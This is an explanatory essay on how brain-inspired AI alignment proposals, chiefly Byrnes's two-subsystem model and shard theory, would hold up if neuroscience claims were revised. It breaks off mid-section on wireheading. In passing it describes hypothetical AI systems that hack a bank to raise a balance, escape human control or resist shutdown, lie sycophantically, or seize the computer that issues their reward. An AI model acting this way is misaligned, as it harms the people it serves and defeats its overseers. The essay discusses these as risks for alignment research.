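# How well brain-based AI alignment proposals survive revisions in neuroscience

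## What these proposals take from the brain, and what would make them robust

AI alignment means getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, define the problem in terms of behaviour, as getting AI systems to act in ways that humans prefer. They call it urgent because people are handing consequential tasks to AI agents whose pace, scale and opacity make supervision hard. A common example, used in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, is the paper-clip maximiser, an imaginary system told to make as many paper clips as possible, which does so at the expense of human health and safety. The system causes this harm without malfunctioning, because its objective leaves out most of what people care about.

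Several AI alignment proposals start from the human brain. They rest on claims about how people come to want things and care about one another, many of which neuroscientists dispute or have recently revised. How much a revision weakens a proposal depends on how the proposal uses the claim.

### Reward and the brain

Most of these proposals borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) describes the task as maximising future reward by matching situations to actions. The reward is a number. Programmers write a rule, called the reward function, that sets this number according to what has just happened. In a chess program, the function might give one point for a win and nothing for anything else, and the system works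 out for itself how to play.

Reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, so a learner needs some way to judge its progress in the meantime. Temporal-difference learning is one widely used method. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward is still to come from each situation. After every step it computes a reward prediction error, which compares what it received and now expects with what it expected a moment before:

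error = reward just received + γ × V(new situation) − V(old situation)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error raises the estimate for the old situation and a negative error lowers it. Suppose γ is 1 and a bell always sounds shortly before food worth 1. At first the bell has a value of 0, so the food produces an error of 1. After many repetitions the bell has a value of 1, so the food produces no error. The error of 1 now occurs at the bell, because nothing predicted it.

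If a light then regularly precedes the bell, the light gains value too, even if it is never paired directly with food. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. Hassabis and colleagues single it out among the animal learning findings that temporal-difference methods grew out of.

The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handles perception, planning and language. Beneath it lies the striatum, which helps select actions and receives much of the brain's dopamine, a chemical messenger that neurons release around rewards, cues and actions. The hypothalamus and brainstem, evolutionarily old structures also under the cortex, run hunger, pain, reflexes and many instincts. They also process some sensory information themselves. For example, neuroscientist Adam Marblestone writes in the magazine Asterisk that the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, detects movement, faces and threats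 before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

Marblestone recounts how researchers found that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel reward prediction errors, which encouraged them to describe the brain as a reinforcement learner. If the brain is a reinforcement learner, it must also have something like a reward function. The usual candidates are innate drives, which are evolved circuits that make something rewarding or aversive without prior learning. For example, food is rewarding to a hungry newborn.

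### Why anyone looks to the brain

Engineers who want to build a capable system that cares about people can study humans, the best-documented case of a powerful learner that often ends up caring about others. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might help, calls humans the only known agents capable of general intelligence, and adds that they explore safely, understand what others mean and can cooperate. It is debatable how far the newest AI systems have weakened the claim that humans are the only such agents, but the case for studying humans depends little on that claim.

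Humans are also a flawed example to copy. Mineault and colleagues cite warfare, systematic bias and favouritism towards family and political allies, and they recommend selecting particular good properties of the brain rather than copying all of it.

The main proposals disagree about what to take from the brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that all human desires come directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. He concludes that the builders of brain-like AGI (a hypothetical AI of human-level generality that uses the brain's principles of learning and motivation) must find a reward function that produces concern for people. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, treats values as by-products of reward. In this theory, values are learned influences on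 decisions, called shards, each of which becomes active in particular contexts. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that empathy emerges because people model others "with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves". *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) reports an attempt to induce something similar in language models by training them to make their internal representations of self and other more alike. Mineault and colleagues want to start by recording and mapping brains on a large scale and inferring the reward functions that brains learn from. Engineers would then build the properties identified this way into machines.

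### Four uses of a brain claim

A claim about the brain can be a necessary premise of a proposal, so that the proposal's conclusion does not follow without it. Byrnes wants researchers to reverse-engineer human social instincts, and he expects to find their source in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If those cells turned out to play only a minor part in compassion, a complete map of them would give a programmer little idea of what to write in an AGI's reward function. That discovery would remove Byrnes's argument for the programme, but it would not prove that the programme must fail, since another argument might support it.

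A proposal can also depend on premises that aren't about the brain. Marblestone grants that if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, Byrnes's model has little bearing on AI safety, however good it is as neuroscience.

Revisions in neuroscience matter much less to a proposal that uses the brain as proof that something is possible. Hassabis and colleagues call the human brain "the only existing proof" that human-level general intelligence can exist. The parallel argument in alignment is that a learning process can produce a mind that cares about others, because it has done so many times. New findings about the brain's mechanisms hardly affect this argument, because we can observe that people care about each other without knowing how the brain makes them do so.

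But a proposal that cites human decency as an example of what brains can learn loses support if that decency depends on more than the brain. *Alignment is social* describes the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies as getting self-interested humans to act in ways that are good for others, and Voudouris and colleagues observe that social norms and institutions do not yet constrain AI systems. If people behave well largely because of laws, reputations and neighbours, then human decency is evidence about brains inside societies, and weaker evidence about what a brain's learning rules would produce alone.

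Brain research can also be a source of ideas. When a rat rests after running through a maze, the neurons that tracked its position fire again in the same sequence. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, explain how this "replay" inspired part of DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score. DQN stores some of its past experience and goes over it again offline. It would play just as well if neuroscientists found that replay does nothing for rats. An idea that already works in a machine doesn't depend on the biology that inspired it, so Hassabis and colleagues treat biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement".

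An idea that nobody has yet made to work is more vulnerable to revisions in neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues argue that finding a known algorithm in the brain strongly supports its place in a general intelligence, and is a reason to keep working on it even while its results disappoint. If the finding is overturned, anyone who worked on the algorithm for years because of it loses that justification.

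Anthony Zador goes further in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He responds to the familiar point that aeroplanes fly without resembling birds by saying that an aeroplane cannot dive into the water to catch a fish. He argues that what people want from an intelligent machine matches human capacities so closely that only a machine with a brain-like structure could provide it. Anyone who accepts this treats similarity to the brain as a necessary premise, rather than using the brain only as a source of ideas. But progress since 2019 counts against the argument, since the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, owes little to the brain, as Marblestone says.

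The fourth and most delicate use of a brain claim is to describe the values to be copied. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, suggest that human values might divide into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution, and that an AI system could start from such a description and refine it by observing people. A mistake in the description is then a mistake in the system's goals. Ordinary performance tests may well miss it, because a system that perfectly matches the wrong description will pass any test based on it.

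Sarma and colleagues note that researchers disagree about what emotions are. Some regard them as conserved evolutionary programmes, while others, such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, think that people construct them mostly through social inference. If Barrett is right, the "mammalian" share of human values may be much smaller than it looks. Sarma and colleagues therefore call for systematic replication of the "linchpin results" on which such descriptions of human values depend.

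Their design does limit the damage, because the description is only a starting point. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) likewise has the system correct its understanding through observation, hypotheses and interaction with people. A system that starts with a poor description then needs more examples, and if it already acts in the world while it learns, it also makes more mistakes.

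### A test for revised claims

Planners have faced the same difficulty. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* presents a method, which began in military planning, for finding assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan's success depends heavily on them, and vulnerable, meaning that events could overturn them. When the research organisation RAND applied the method to the US Army's plans, it treated an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes.

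For a brain claim the procedure is to take the argument as its holder states it, write the revised claim in place of the old one, and see whether the argument still goes through. There are three possible results:

- A weaker claim suffices, and the conclusion stands.
- The conclusion must change.
- The claim was never needed, and the proposal loses only some background.

Dewar's example, a dinner for two on a restaurant patio, can be extended slightly to cover all three results. The planner assumes the evening will be warm. If it is cool but dry, the couple can keep their coats on and still eat outside. If it rains, they can still have dinner, but indoors. If the planner also wrongly believed that the restaurant was the oldest in town, the plan does not need to change.

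Sutskever gave a real example in the same podcast interview. He finds it mysterious how evolution gave people desires as abstract as wanting to be in good standing with others. He had guessed that the genome might mark out a location in the cortex and make people care about activity there, since brain regions sit in roughly the same place in everyone. He then rejected the guess because some people who lose half of their brain in childhood still have all the regions, packed into the remaining hemisphere, so the locations cannot be fixed.

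Whether a claim about the brain matters depends on the conclusion it is supposed to support. The failed guess doesn't affect the conclusion that people reliably care about their social standing, because the evidence for that is how people behave. It does affect an engineer who hoped to copy the mechanism by tying reward to activity at a fixed place in an artificial network. The method might still work, but the engineer can no longer cite evolution's use of it in the brain as a precedent.

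The result "a weaker claim suffices" is also easy to misuse. Almost any refuted claim has a vaguer version that is still true, and a proposal's defenders can always fall back on it. This defense succeeds only if the proposal's argument still works when the vaguer claim replaces the refuted one.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how the test bears on confidence. Suppose a proposal has four necessary premises, which are independent and each have a 0.8 probability of being true. The probability that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. At least one premise is therefore probably false, even though each looks fairly safe on its own.

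Now suppose that two of the premises are stronger than the argument requires, and that weaker versions, each with a probability of 0.95, would support the conclusion equally well. The product becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.58. It rises without any new knowledge about the brain, because a weaker claim is true whenever the stronger one is, and in some other cases too.

Each figure is the probability that all the premises hold. The conclusion may still be true for an unrelated reason if a premise fails, so its probability is at least that high.

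The product should include only the claims a proposal needs. If a critic added a fifth claim, with a probability of 0.6, that the proposal mentions but does not use, the first figure would drop from 0.41 to 0.25 for no good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the general result that if a premise is irrelevant to an argument's validity, its uncertainty does not carry over to the conclusion.

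Premises are independent if learning whether one is true doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Claims about the brain are rarely independent. For instance, if the cortex starts life with no useful content, any inborn social drives must be located somewhere else, so evidence for the first claim is also evidence for the second. Without independence, the separate probabilities only set limits on the joint probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (1 minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Four premises at 0.8 have a total uncertainty of 0.8, so the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.2. The probability that all the premises are true also cannot exceed the probability of the least likely premise.

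| Premises | All true, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Two at 0.8, two at 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Weakening two premises therefore helps most in the worst case, raising the guaranteed minimum from 0.2 to 0.5. The best case does not improve as long as any premise stays at 0.8.

However, a weaker premise may support only a weaker conclusion. If all human desires trace back to the hypothalamus and brainstem, a full account of those structures would have to include the source of compassion. If the premise covers many desires rather than all, the account might not include it. Comparing 0.41 with 0.58 is therefore fair only when both sets of premises lead to the same conclusion, because otherwise the higher number reflects confidence in a weaker one.

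## The view that evolved circuits steer a learning brain

Steven Byrnes, a former physicist now at the Astera Institute, has worked out in detail how the evolved parts of a brain might direct the parts that learn, because he wants to know how anyone could use a brain-like AGI safely. He published this work as a series of online posts in 2022 and has kept rewriting it, with a large revision in January 2026 and smaller ones that May and June.

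### Two subsystems

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes groups every part of the brain that "learns from scratch" into a Learning Subsystem. A part learns from scratch if its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. He estimates that this subsystem takes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. It includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala (involved in fear and other emotions) and the cerebellum (which helps coordinate movement). He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem.

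Learning from scratch is a narrower idea than the "blank slate". Genes can still specify the learning algorithms, the wiring between regions and how fast each region learns. Similarly, engineers may design an image-recognition network to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, but it can't recognise anything before training. Many evolutionary psychologists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

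Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to what programmers call business logic, the code that carries out specific practical rules, such as which forms to attach to a Californian tax return. The brain's rules include "when cold, get goosebumps". Some of them work without learning. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when it detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey.

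Other rules train the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks that squirrel and human cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms, but that squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to pursue status because their brainstems reward different things. Similarly, one program can master either chess or Go, depending on the reward and data it gets.

This division resembles the "triune brain", a theory from the 1960s and 70s in which evolution stacked a mammalian brain and then a human one on top of a reptilian one. That theory is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers half a billion years ago. Byrnes also rejects this evolutionary story. He thinks early vertebrates had simple versions of both subsystems, and that both have grown since. The telencephalon, which mostly learns from scratch in his account, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's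 and 87% of a human's. His model needs both kinds of circuit to exist today, regardless of which came first.

### Why innate circuits cannot read learned concepts

Marblestone, who explains Byrnes's theory in Asterisk, gives the example of making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. Suppose a young researcher, Maya, gives a talk and shows a slide with the wrong sign in its main equation. Helen, whose papers Maya has admired for years, frowns in the front row, and Maya feels ashamed.

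Byrnes holds that all such feelings depend, directly or indirectly, on innate circuits in the Steering Subsystem. But those circuits don't represent equations, scientists or reputations, so how could they react correctly to Helen's frown?

Genes can wire a brainstem detector for expanding dark shapes to a circuit that triggers running, because both develop in much the same way in every mouse. They can't do this with a detector in the visual cortex, because which neurons there come to represent such a shape depends on what each mouse learns, and perhaps none will. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have separate visual systems in the cortex and the brainstem. He says he would deliberately put two sensory systems into an AGI, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden had presented the duplication as a sign of clumsy evolutionary design.

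Maya's case is harder still, because evolution could not have prepared anyone for scientific talks. Her knowledge of Helen is stored in connections among cortical neurons. Byrnes likens this knowledge to a vast table of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", with no labels that an innate circuit could look up. Marblestone connects this to what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols get connected to the things they stand for.

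### Thought Assessors

Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict a particular innate signal, such as goosebumps, tears or a racing heart. One especially important assessor predicts "valence", or how good or bad the current thought is overall. He places most of the assessors in the striatum and related areas, including part of the amygdala.

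Maya's shame might develop as follows:

1. When Maya is a small child, a few simple cues, such as an angry shout, set off an innate reaction. Her heart races and the moment feels bad.
2. An assessor for this reaction receives input from many cortical neurons. Some of them were active just before the shout, including those that represented her father noticing a broken vase.
3. The reaction shows what the assessor should have predicted. Connections from neurons that help the prediction get stronger, and the others get weaker. This is supervised learning, the method engineers use to train an image classifier on labelled photographs, with the innate reaction as the label.
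4. Over the years the assessor comes to respond to subtler situations, such as a teacher's disappointment.
5. When Helen frowns, the assessor predicts the reaction strongly. The innate circuits receive this prediction, with no information about Helen or the equation, and they produce the racing heart and the bad feeling.

When the innate circuits have no evidence of their own, they usually adopt the prediction, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". Otherwise they can override it. For example, an animal that has learned to dislike a very salty taste will predict negative valence when it expects that taste. But if its body is short of salt, its innate circuits can override the prediction and make the prospect attractive, even if the animal has never enjoyed salt before.

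The same arrangement lets the assessors look further ahead. In Byrnes's simplified model, each assessor tries to output now what the innate signal will be a fraction of a second later. Its error is therefore:

during an override: error = innate signal now − prediction a moment ago

while deferring: error = prediction now − prediction a moment ago

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya's assessor outputs 0.2 when she spots the wrong sign and 0.7 a moment later, when Helen frowns. If the innate circuits are deferring, the error is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The assessor will then respond more strongly the next time Maya spots a mistake, before anyone frowns.

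This is close to temporal-difference learning, which also uses a later estimate to correct an earlier one. Textbook versions estimate the sum of all future rewards, whereas Byrnes thinks brains come closer to predicting the next override. He points out that people don't remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20. He thinks his larger argument depends little on this choice.

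Valence also influences what people think. If Maya considers claiming she put the error there on purpose, and the thought has strongly negative valence, her cortex drops it and produces another. The two subsystems are therefore parts of a single decision-making process, and Byrnes warns against picturing them as agents competing for control.

Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", but he cites findings that fit it. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. One would expect something like this if a brain trained many assessors side by side. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of its tutor's song, so a reward signal can depend on something the animal has learned. These findings make the theory's components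 more believable, but they are much weaker evidence that human shame works this way. Byrnes admits he has no very solid evidence for or against the fine-grained wiring he expects to find in the amygdala.

### From the brain to a warning about AI

Byrnes's alignment argument in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* begins with the claim that a brain-like AGI will have a "reward function slot" in its source code, which programmers will have to fill and can fill with whatever they want. He expects the easiest choices to be dangerous.

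Some drives are probably necessary for the system to become intelligent. One is curiosity, since a learner that starts out knowing nothing needs something to make it explore. With curiosity alone, it might keep studying things like the shapes of clouds, so it may also need a drive to attend to people and language. Human newborns seem to have a similar drive to attend to faces and speech.

Byrnes thinks a mind can be intelligent without social instincts such as sympathy and guilt. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science, language and ethics and carry out elaborate plans without being moved by ethical considerations. If he is right, engineers can build an AGI without finding out how sympathy works, and competition will encourage them to skip that step. But Byrnes grants that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating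 people than toys. They also grow up in societies where most people have typical social instincts. They therefore show that a person can be intelligent without typical sympathy, but not that a mind with no social instincts could learn everything a person does.

The engineers will then reward the system for whatever they want done. Byrnes imagines a programmer who wants an AI to make money and writes a reward function based on a bank balance. This works while the AI is weak, but once it becomes more capable, it might find that borrowing money or hacking the bank's website also raises the balance.

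An AGI might try to escape human control because of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Many long-term goals are easier to achieve with money and influence, and nearly all are harder to achieve if the AGI is switched off. Byrnes says this tendency isn't inevitable, because it comes from preferences about the future state of the world. But he thinks an AGI without such preferences would accomplish little, and its makers would lose out to less cautious competitors.

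Byrnes says that nobody knows how to write a reward function for doing what the AI's supervisor wants, though rewarding that sounds safer. He also doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to become kind by itself. He points out that if the game-playing program MuZero received a reward of 0 whatever it did, it would act randomly forever and never start fighting for justice. This shows that such a program needs some reward to develop any goals, but not that each thing a learner comes to care about needs its own innate drive. A learner with a rich enough set of other rewards might still develop concern for people.

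The argument applies to reinforcement learning agents. Byrnes expects that large language models will not reach general intelligence, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) he predicts that the AI field will return to such agents.

### Jeff Hawkins's opposite conclusion

Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of the brain research company Numenta, divides the brain in a similar way, and Byrnes credits him as an influence. Yet in his book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argues against the idea that AGI poses a risk of catastrophic accidents.

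Byrnes paraphrases Hawkins's argument, though he admits he may be "a bit mean" to it. The cortex learns a model of the world, which, like a map, "by itself has no goals or values". Greed and the urge for self-preservation come from what Hawkins calls the old brain. Hawkins's research aims to copy only the cortex, so the artificial cortex should have no dangerous motives.

Byrnes accepts nearly all of these steps, but he objects that "a cortex by itself was never the plan". Hawkins also expects future AGIs to have something that does the job of the old brain, because a map doesn't do anything until someone uses it. Whether the complete system is safe depends on how engineers design this second part, which Hawkins barely discusses.

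Hawkins could answer that people should build only the map and make all the decisions themselves. This would avoid the danger of badly designed drives, although people could still use the map to do harm. But if Byrnes is right that learning needs a curiosity drive to get started, a cortex without drives might never produce a very good map. Even if some companies build only the map, others could add a reward function and sell the result as an agent.

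Byrnes also suspects that Hawkins places nobler motives, such as wanting to understand the universe, in the cortex and only hunger, lust and the like in the old brain. Hawkins writes that "we", meaning the model in the neocortex, are trapped with an ignorant old brain that could ruin our plans for a better future. Byrnes replies that a model with no goals could not want a better future. He gives the example of a hunger striker who resists eating for the sake of freedom. He traces the striker's concern for freedom to an innate drive, though people tend to describe such resistance as reason overcoming instinct. Byrnes asks why the striker cares about freedom rather than, say, ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes. Any reason the striker gives invites the same question, until something simply feels good or bad, and Byrnes attributes that feeling to the drive.

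This reply shows an inconsistency in Hawkins's position, but it doesn't prove Byrnes's alternative, since Hawkins could give up the claim that the cortex has no goals. Their main disagreement about safety is over what people will build and how well they will design its drives, and their shared picture of the brain cannot settle either question.

### Human social drives as a model

Byrnes hopes the human brain can also suggest a solution. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he says that human social instincts seem to show that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents. If researchers knew how those instincts worked, they might be able to write a similar reward function for an AGI. Another route he considers is for engineers to choose a motivation and find a way to install it directly.

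In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gave examples of how social instincts might work, but only to indicate what kind of algorithm researchers should look for. He made a specific proposal in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It starts with innate detectors for faces, voices and eye contact, which switch on a signal that Maya is thinking about another person. An assessor helps the signal switch on when that person is elsewhere.

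The signal briefly draws Maya's attention away from her own bodily sensations. For a fraction of a second, the patterns in her cortex that represent feelings can reflect how Helen seems to feel. An assessor that learned from Maya's own displeasure now responds to Helen's, and because the "other person" signal is on, the innate circuits can treat its output as information about Helen. The assessor must not learn during these moments, because Helen's displeasure often occurs without Maya's, and learning from those cases would gradually stop the assessor from responding to Helen's.

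Two further quantities determine the effect on Maya. One is whether her brain classes Helen as a friend or an enemy, and the other is her arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Roughly:

reward = friend (+1) or enemy (−1) × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose Helen's apparent pleasure is −0.5 and Maya's arousal is 0.8. If Maya's brain classes Helen as a friend, the reward is −0.4, and Maya feels bad. If it classes Helen as an enemy, the reward is +0.4, and Maya enjoys Helen's displeasure. With a friendly stranger who matters little to Maya, her arousal might be only 0.2 and the reward −0.1.

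Byrnes calls this the compassion/spite circuit, and he thinks it also makes people want approval. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about you. People therefore learn to want others both to feel good in general and to feel good about them. *Social drives 1* (2025) separates these effects into Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward when they concern friends and people one admires. Maya's shame is mainly a case of negative Approval Reward.

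Byrnes stresses that people can receive these rewards merely by thinking. If Maya realises that evening that one of Helen's odd remarks was a compliment, she feels good at once, although nothing around her has changed. He uses the example of a spider to explain why such a system is useful. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes. The assessors prevent this by triggering the bad feeling whenever a person believes a spider is nearby.

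An accurate description of these drives would not be a finished design for an AGI. Sympathy Reward makes other people's suffering unpleasant, which encourages people to help, but also to look away or convince themselves that the sufferer is fine. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says that Approval Reward makes people want to help and follow norms, but also leads to lying, sycophancy and hiding from blame. He left open whether an AGI should have either drive.

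A reader objected that Approval Reward might sustain the habit of punishing people who break norms but could not start it, because punishing someone earns approval only where people already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes agreed and suggested that people first become hostile to those who get in their way, and that observers then learn to read this hostility as a sign of what someone values. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the friend-or-enemy setting, and Byrnes had not worked out how that setting changes.

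Byrnes is much more confident about the innate detectors and the assessors than about this circuit. As far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the neurons that would class people as friends or enemies. He also used to think that people want the approval of those they admire, but now thinks they want the approval of anyone with whom an interaction feels important. On the newer view, Maya would feel nearly as ashamed in front of a powerful boss she didn't admire. He still presents the latest version of the paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (27 May 2026), as a sketch of an answer.

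### Which brain claims the argument needs

Byrnes concludes that a brain-like AGI with an obvious reward function will probably be dangerous, and that researchers should work out how human social drives operate and use what they learn. These two conclusions depend on different claims about the brain.

| Claim about the brain | Necessary for the warning? | Necessary for the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| People acquire motives by learning from innate rewards | Yes, if the AGI is modelled on the brain | Yes |
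| Concern for others depends on innate social drives | Yes | Yes |
| General intelligence does not require those drives | Yes | No |
| The hypothalamus and brainstem contain those drives | No | Yes, as Byrnes states it |
| More than 90% of the brain learns from scratch | No | No |
| Thought Assessors connect learned concepts to innate circuits | No | Only that something does |
| The compassion/spite circuit works as described | No | No |
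| Dopamine carries the training signals | No | No |

The claim that concern for others requires innate social drives matters most, because both conclusions depend on it. If ordinary rewards such as food and warmth were enough to make people care about each other, an AGI might also come to care without a special reward function, and researchers would have less reason to look for one in the brain.

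By contrast, the 90% figure could be far off without affecting either conclusion. Even if half of the cortex contained useful inborn knowledge, an engineer could still build an AGI from a network that starts without any, and the AGI's behaviour would still depend heavily on its reward function. The inborn knowledge would matter to the plan if it included part of what makes people kind, because a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would then leave that part out.

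The plan also needs a link between learned concepts and innate circuits, since a drive that couldn't respond to anything learned would be useless in Maya's situation. Thought Assessors are one candidate for this link. If they don't exist, researchers could look for the real link or design an artificial one. Marblestone cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence.

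### Byrnes's corrections to his own neuroscience

Byrnes has already had to revise his account substantially. In 2021 he wrote an essay on dopamine, with diagrams of loops running from the cortex through the striatum and back. He has since said that practically everything in it about neuroanatomy is at least partly wrong and "sometimes very wrong". He no longer remembers why he believed its proposal for how the brain calculates reward prediction errors.

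He mostly stands by the essay's arguments about why a brain would benefit from several kinds of training signal. For example, an animal that gets hit on the head should have flinched a moment earlier. A general signal that things have gone badly doesn't identify which of the animal's many recent actions or omissions was at fault, but a signal dedicated to flinching does, so it can train a predictor to trigger the flinch in time. This argument is about learning, so it holds regardless of which neurons carry the signal.

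He continued to make corrections after he began the series. By July 2024 he had redrawn its anatomical diagrams several times and deleted a passage on the same loops because he considered it mostly wrong and unnecessary. He also withdrew a piece of evidence for specialised dopamine signals after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw convinced him that it had a different explanation.

The warning never depended on the anatomy, so none of this affects it, and correct anatomy would not have made it any more likely to be true.

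The theory of the brain is weaker. Showing that specialised signals would be useful doesn't show that evolution produced them, since animals lack many traits that would be useful to them. Anatomical evidence was supposed to help show that it did, so losing some of that evidence should lower confidence that Thought Assessors exist. They may still be a good idea for an engineer, who can test them in a machine.

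The plan is the most exposed to further corrections because it depends on finding the right neurons. Byrnes suggests finding the brain's innate face detector, tracing where it sends its output, and testing each of those places for the signal that a person is thinking about someone else. He guesses that this signal is in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus, but he isn't certain of that or of exactly where the visual detectors are. An experimenter who started from the wrong detector could spend years testing the wrong cells.

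## The view that values are learned by-products of reward

Steven Byrnes wants engineers to find a reward function that would make a brain-like AGI care about people. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner start from much the same picture of the brain, but ask what a learner comes to want once it has a reward function. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of posts that began that July, argues that the learner mostly comes to want things other than reward.

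Their theory of human values makes three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex is locally randomly initialised. Genes determine its large-scale layout, but the detailed circuits within each region start out random.
- The brain does self-supervised learning. It predicts what it is about to sense and corrects itself when it is wrong, which gives it a model of the world without any need for rewards or a teacher.
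- The brain does reinforcement learning, with rewards that come from simple circuits specified by genes.

### From a taste of juice to a value

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. At first the baby moves its arms more or less at random. When some juice reaches its mouth, the taste of sugar triggers an innate reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the computations that were active just beforehand, such as those that closed its hand around the pouch. This makes the baby more likely to grab the next pouch it sees within reach.

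Later the pouch is sometimes behind the baby, and turning round leads to a reward too. Self-supervised learning has by then given the baby a concept of juice as something that still exists when it is out of sight. Computations that use this concept lead to juice in more situations than a simple grabbing reflex does, so they get more reinforcement. The result is a "juice-shard", which affects the baby's decisions mainly when juice is nearby or comes to mind.

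Once the baby can plan, the shard influences which plan it chooses. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding. In a December 2022 appraisal, the researcher who writes as LawrenceC gives the example of a shard that brings up a memory of drinking juice because recalling it has led to plans that ended with juice. Pope and Turner compare most shards to a thermostat or a bacterium, so "bidding" need not imply a small person inside the baby's head.

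By this stage the baby wants juice, which is different from wanting sweetness or reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, describes friendship in the same way. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke.

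LawrenceC contrasted this account with Byrnes's, in which the brain has complex inborn social drives. Byrnes replied that the contrast was confused, because he more or less agrees that genes can only hard-code rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions, but he wouldn't call the reward circuits "crude". He guesses that fully describing them would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants.

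### Why genes cannot point to a learned concept

Turner supports the theory with an argument about what genes can specify. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can predict which parts of the network will encode it. The engineers therefore can't write a rule in advance that finds the concept and rewards the AI for thinking about it.

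Turner, like Byrnes, thinks genes face the same obstacle. Genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening, because the concept of death is learned. He infers that there are also no inborn detectors for thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or another person's higher status.

Byrnes proposes Thought Assessors to get around the obstacle, and Pope accepts that such predictors could exist. Turner's argument therefore rules out direct links between genes and concepts, but not inborn social drives that work through learning.

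One objection is that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner replies that functions are arranged very differently in the cortex of people who are blind from birth, so a circuit wired to the usual place for thoughts about people would be connected to the wrong place. Yet blind people care about others, which shows that people can come to care without such a circuit, though it doesn't show that sighted people lack one.

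Turner has changed his estimate of how likely the argument is to fail. In 2022 he first put the chance that evolution had found a way round the obstacle at less than 4%. He raised this to about 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3% after reading about chicks, whose supposedly innate pecking develops from movements they make inside the egg. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%. By then researchers had developed gradient routing, a way of training an artificial network to learn particular things in chosen parts. Turner does not know whether genes do anything similar in the cortex, but he now thinks it is possible.

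### Why reward need not become the goal

Many AI safety researchers worry that a system trained with rewards will end up pursuing reward itself, for example by taking control of the computer that issues it. The extreme case is called wireheading, after the idea of running a wire into the brain's reward centres. Hardly anyone wants such a wire, even though people know it might give them enormous pleasure.

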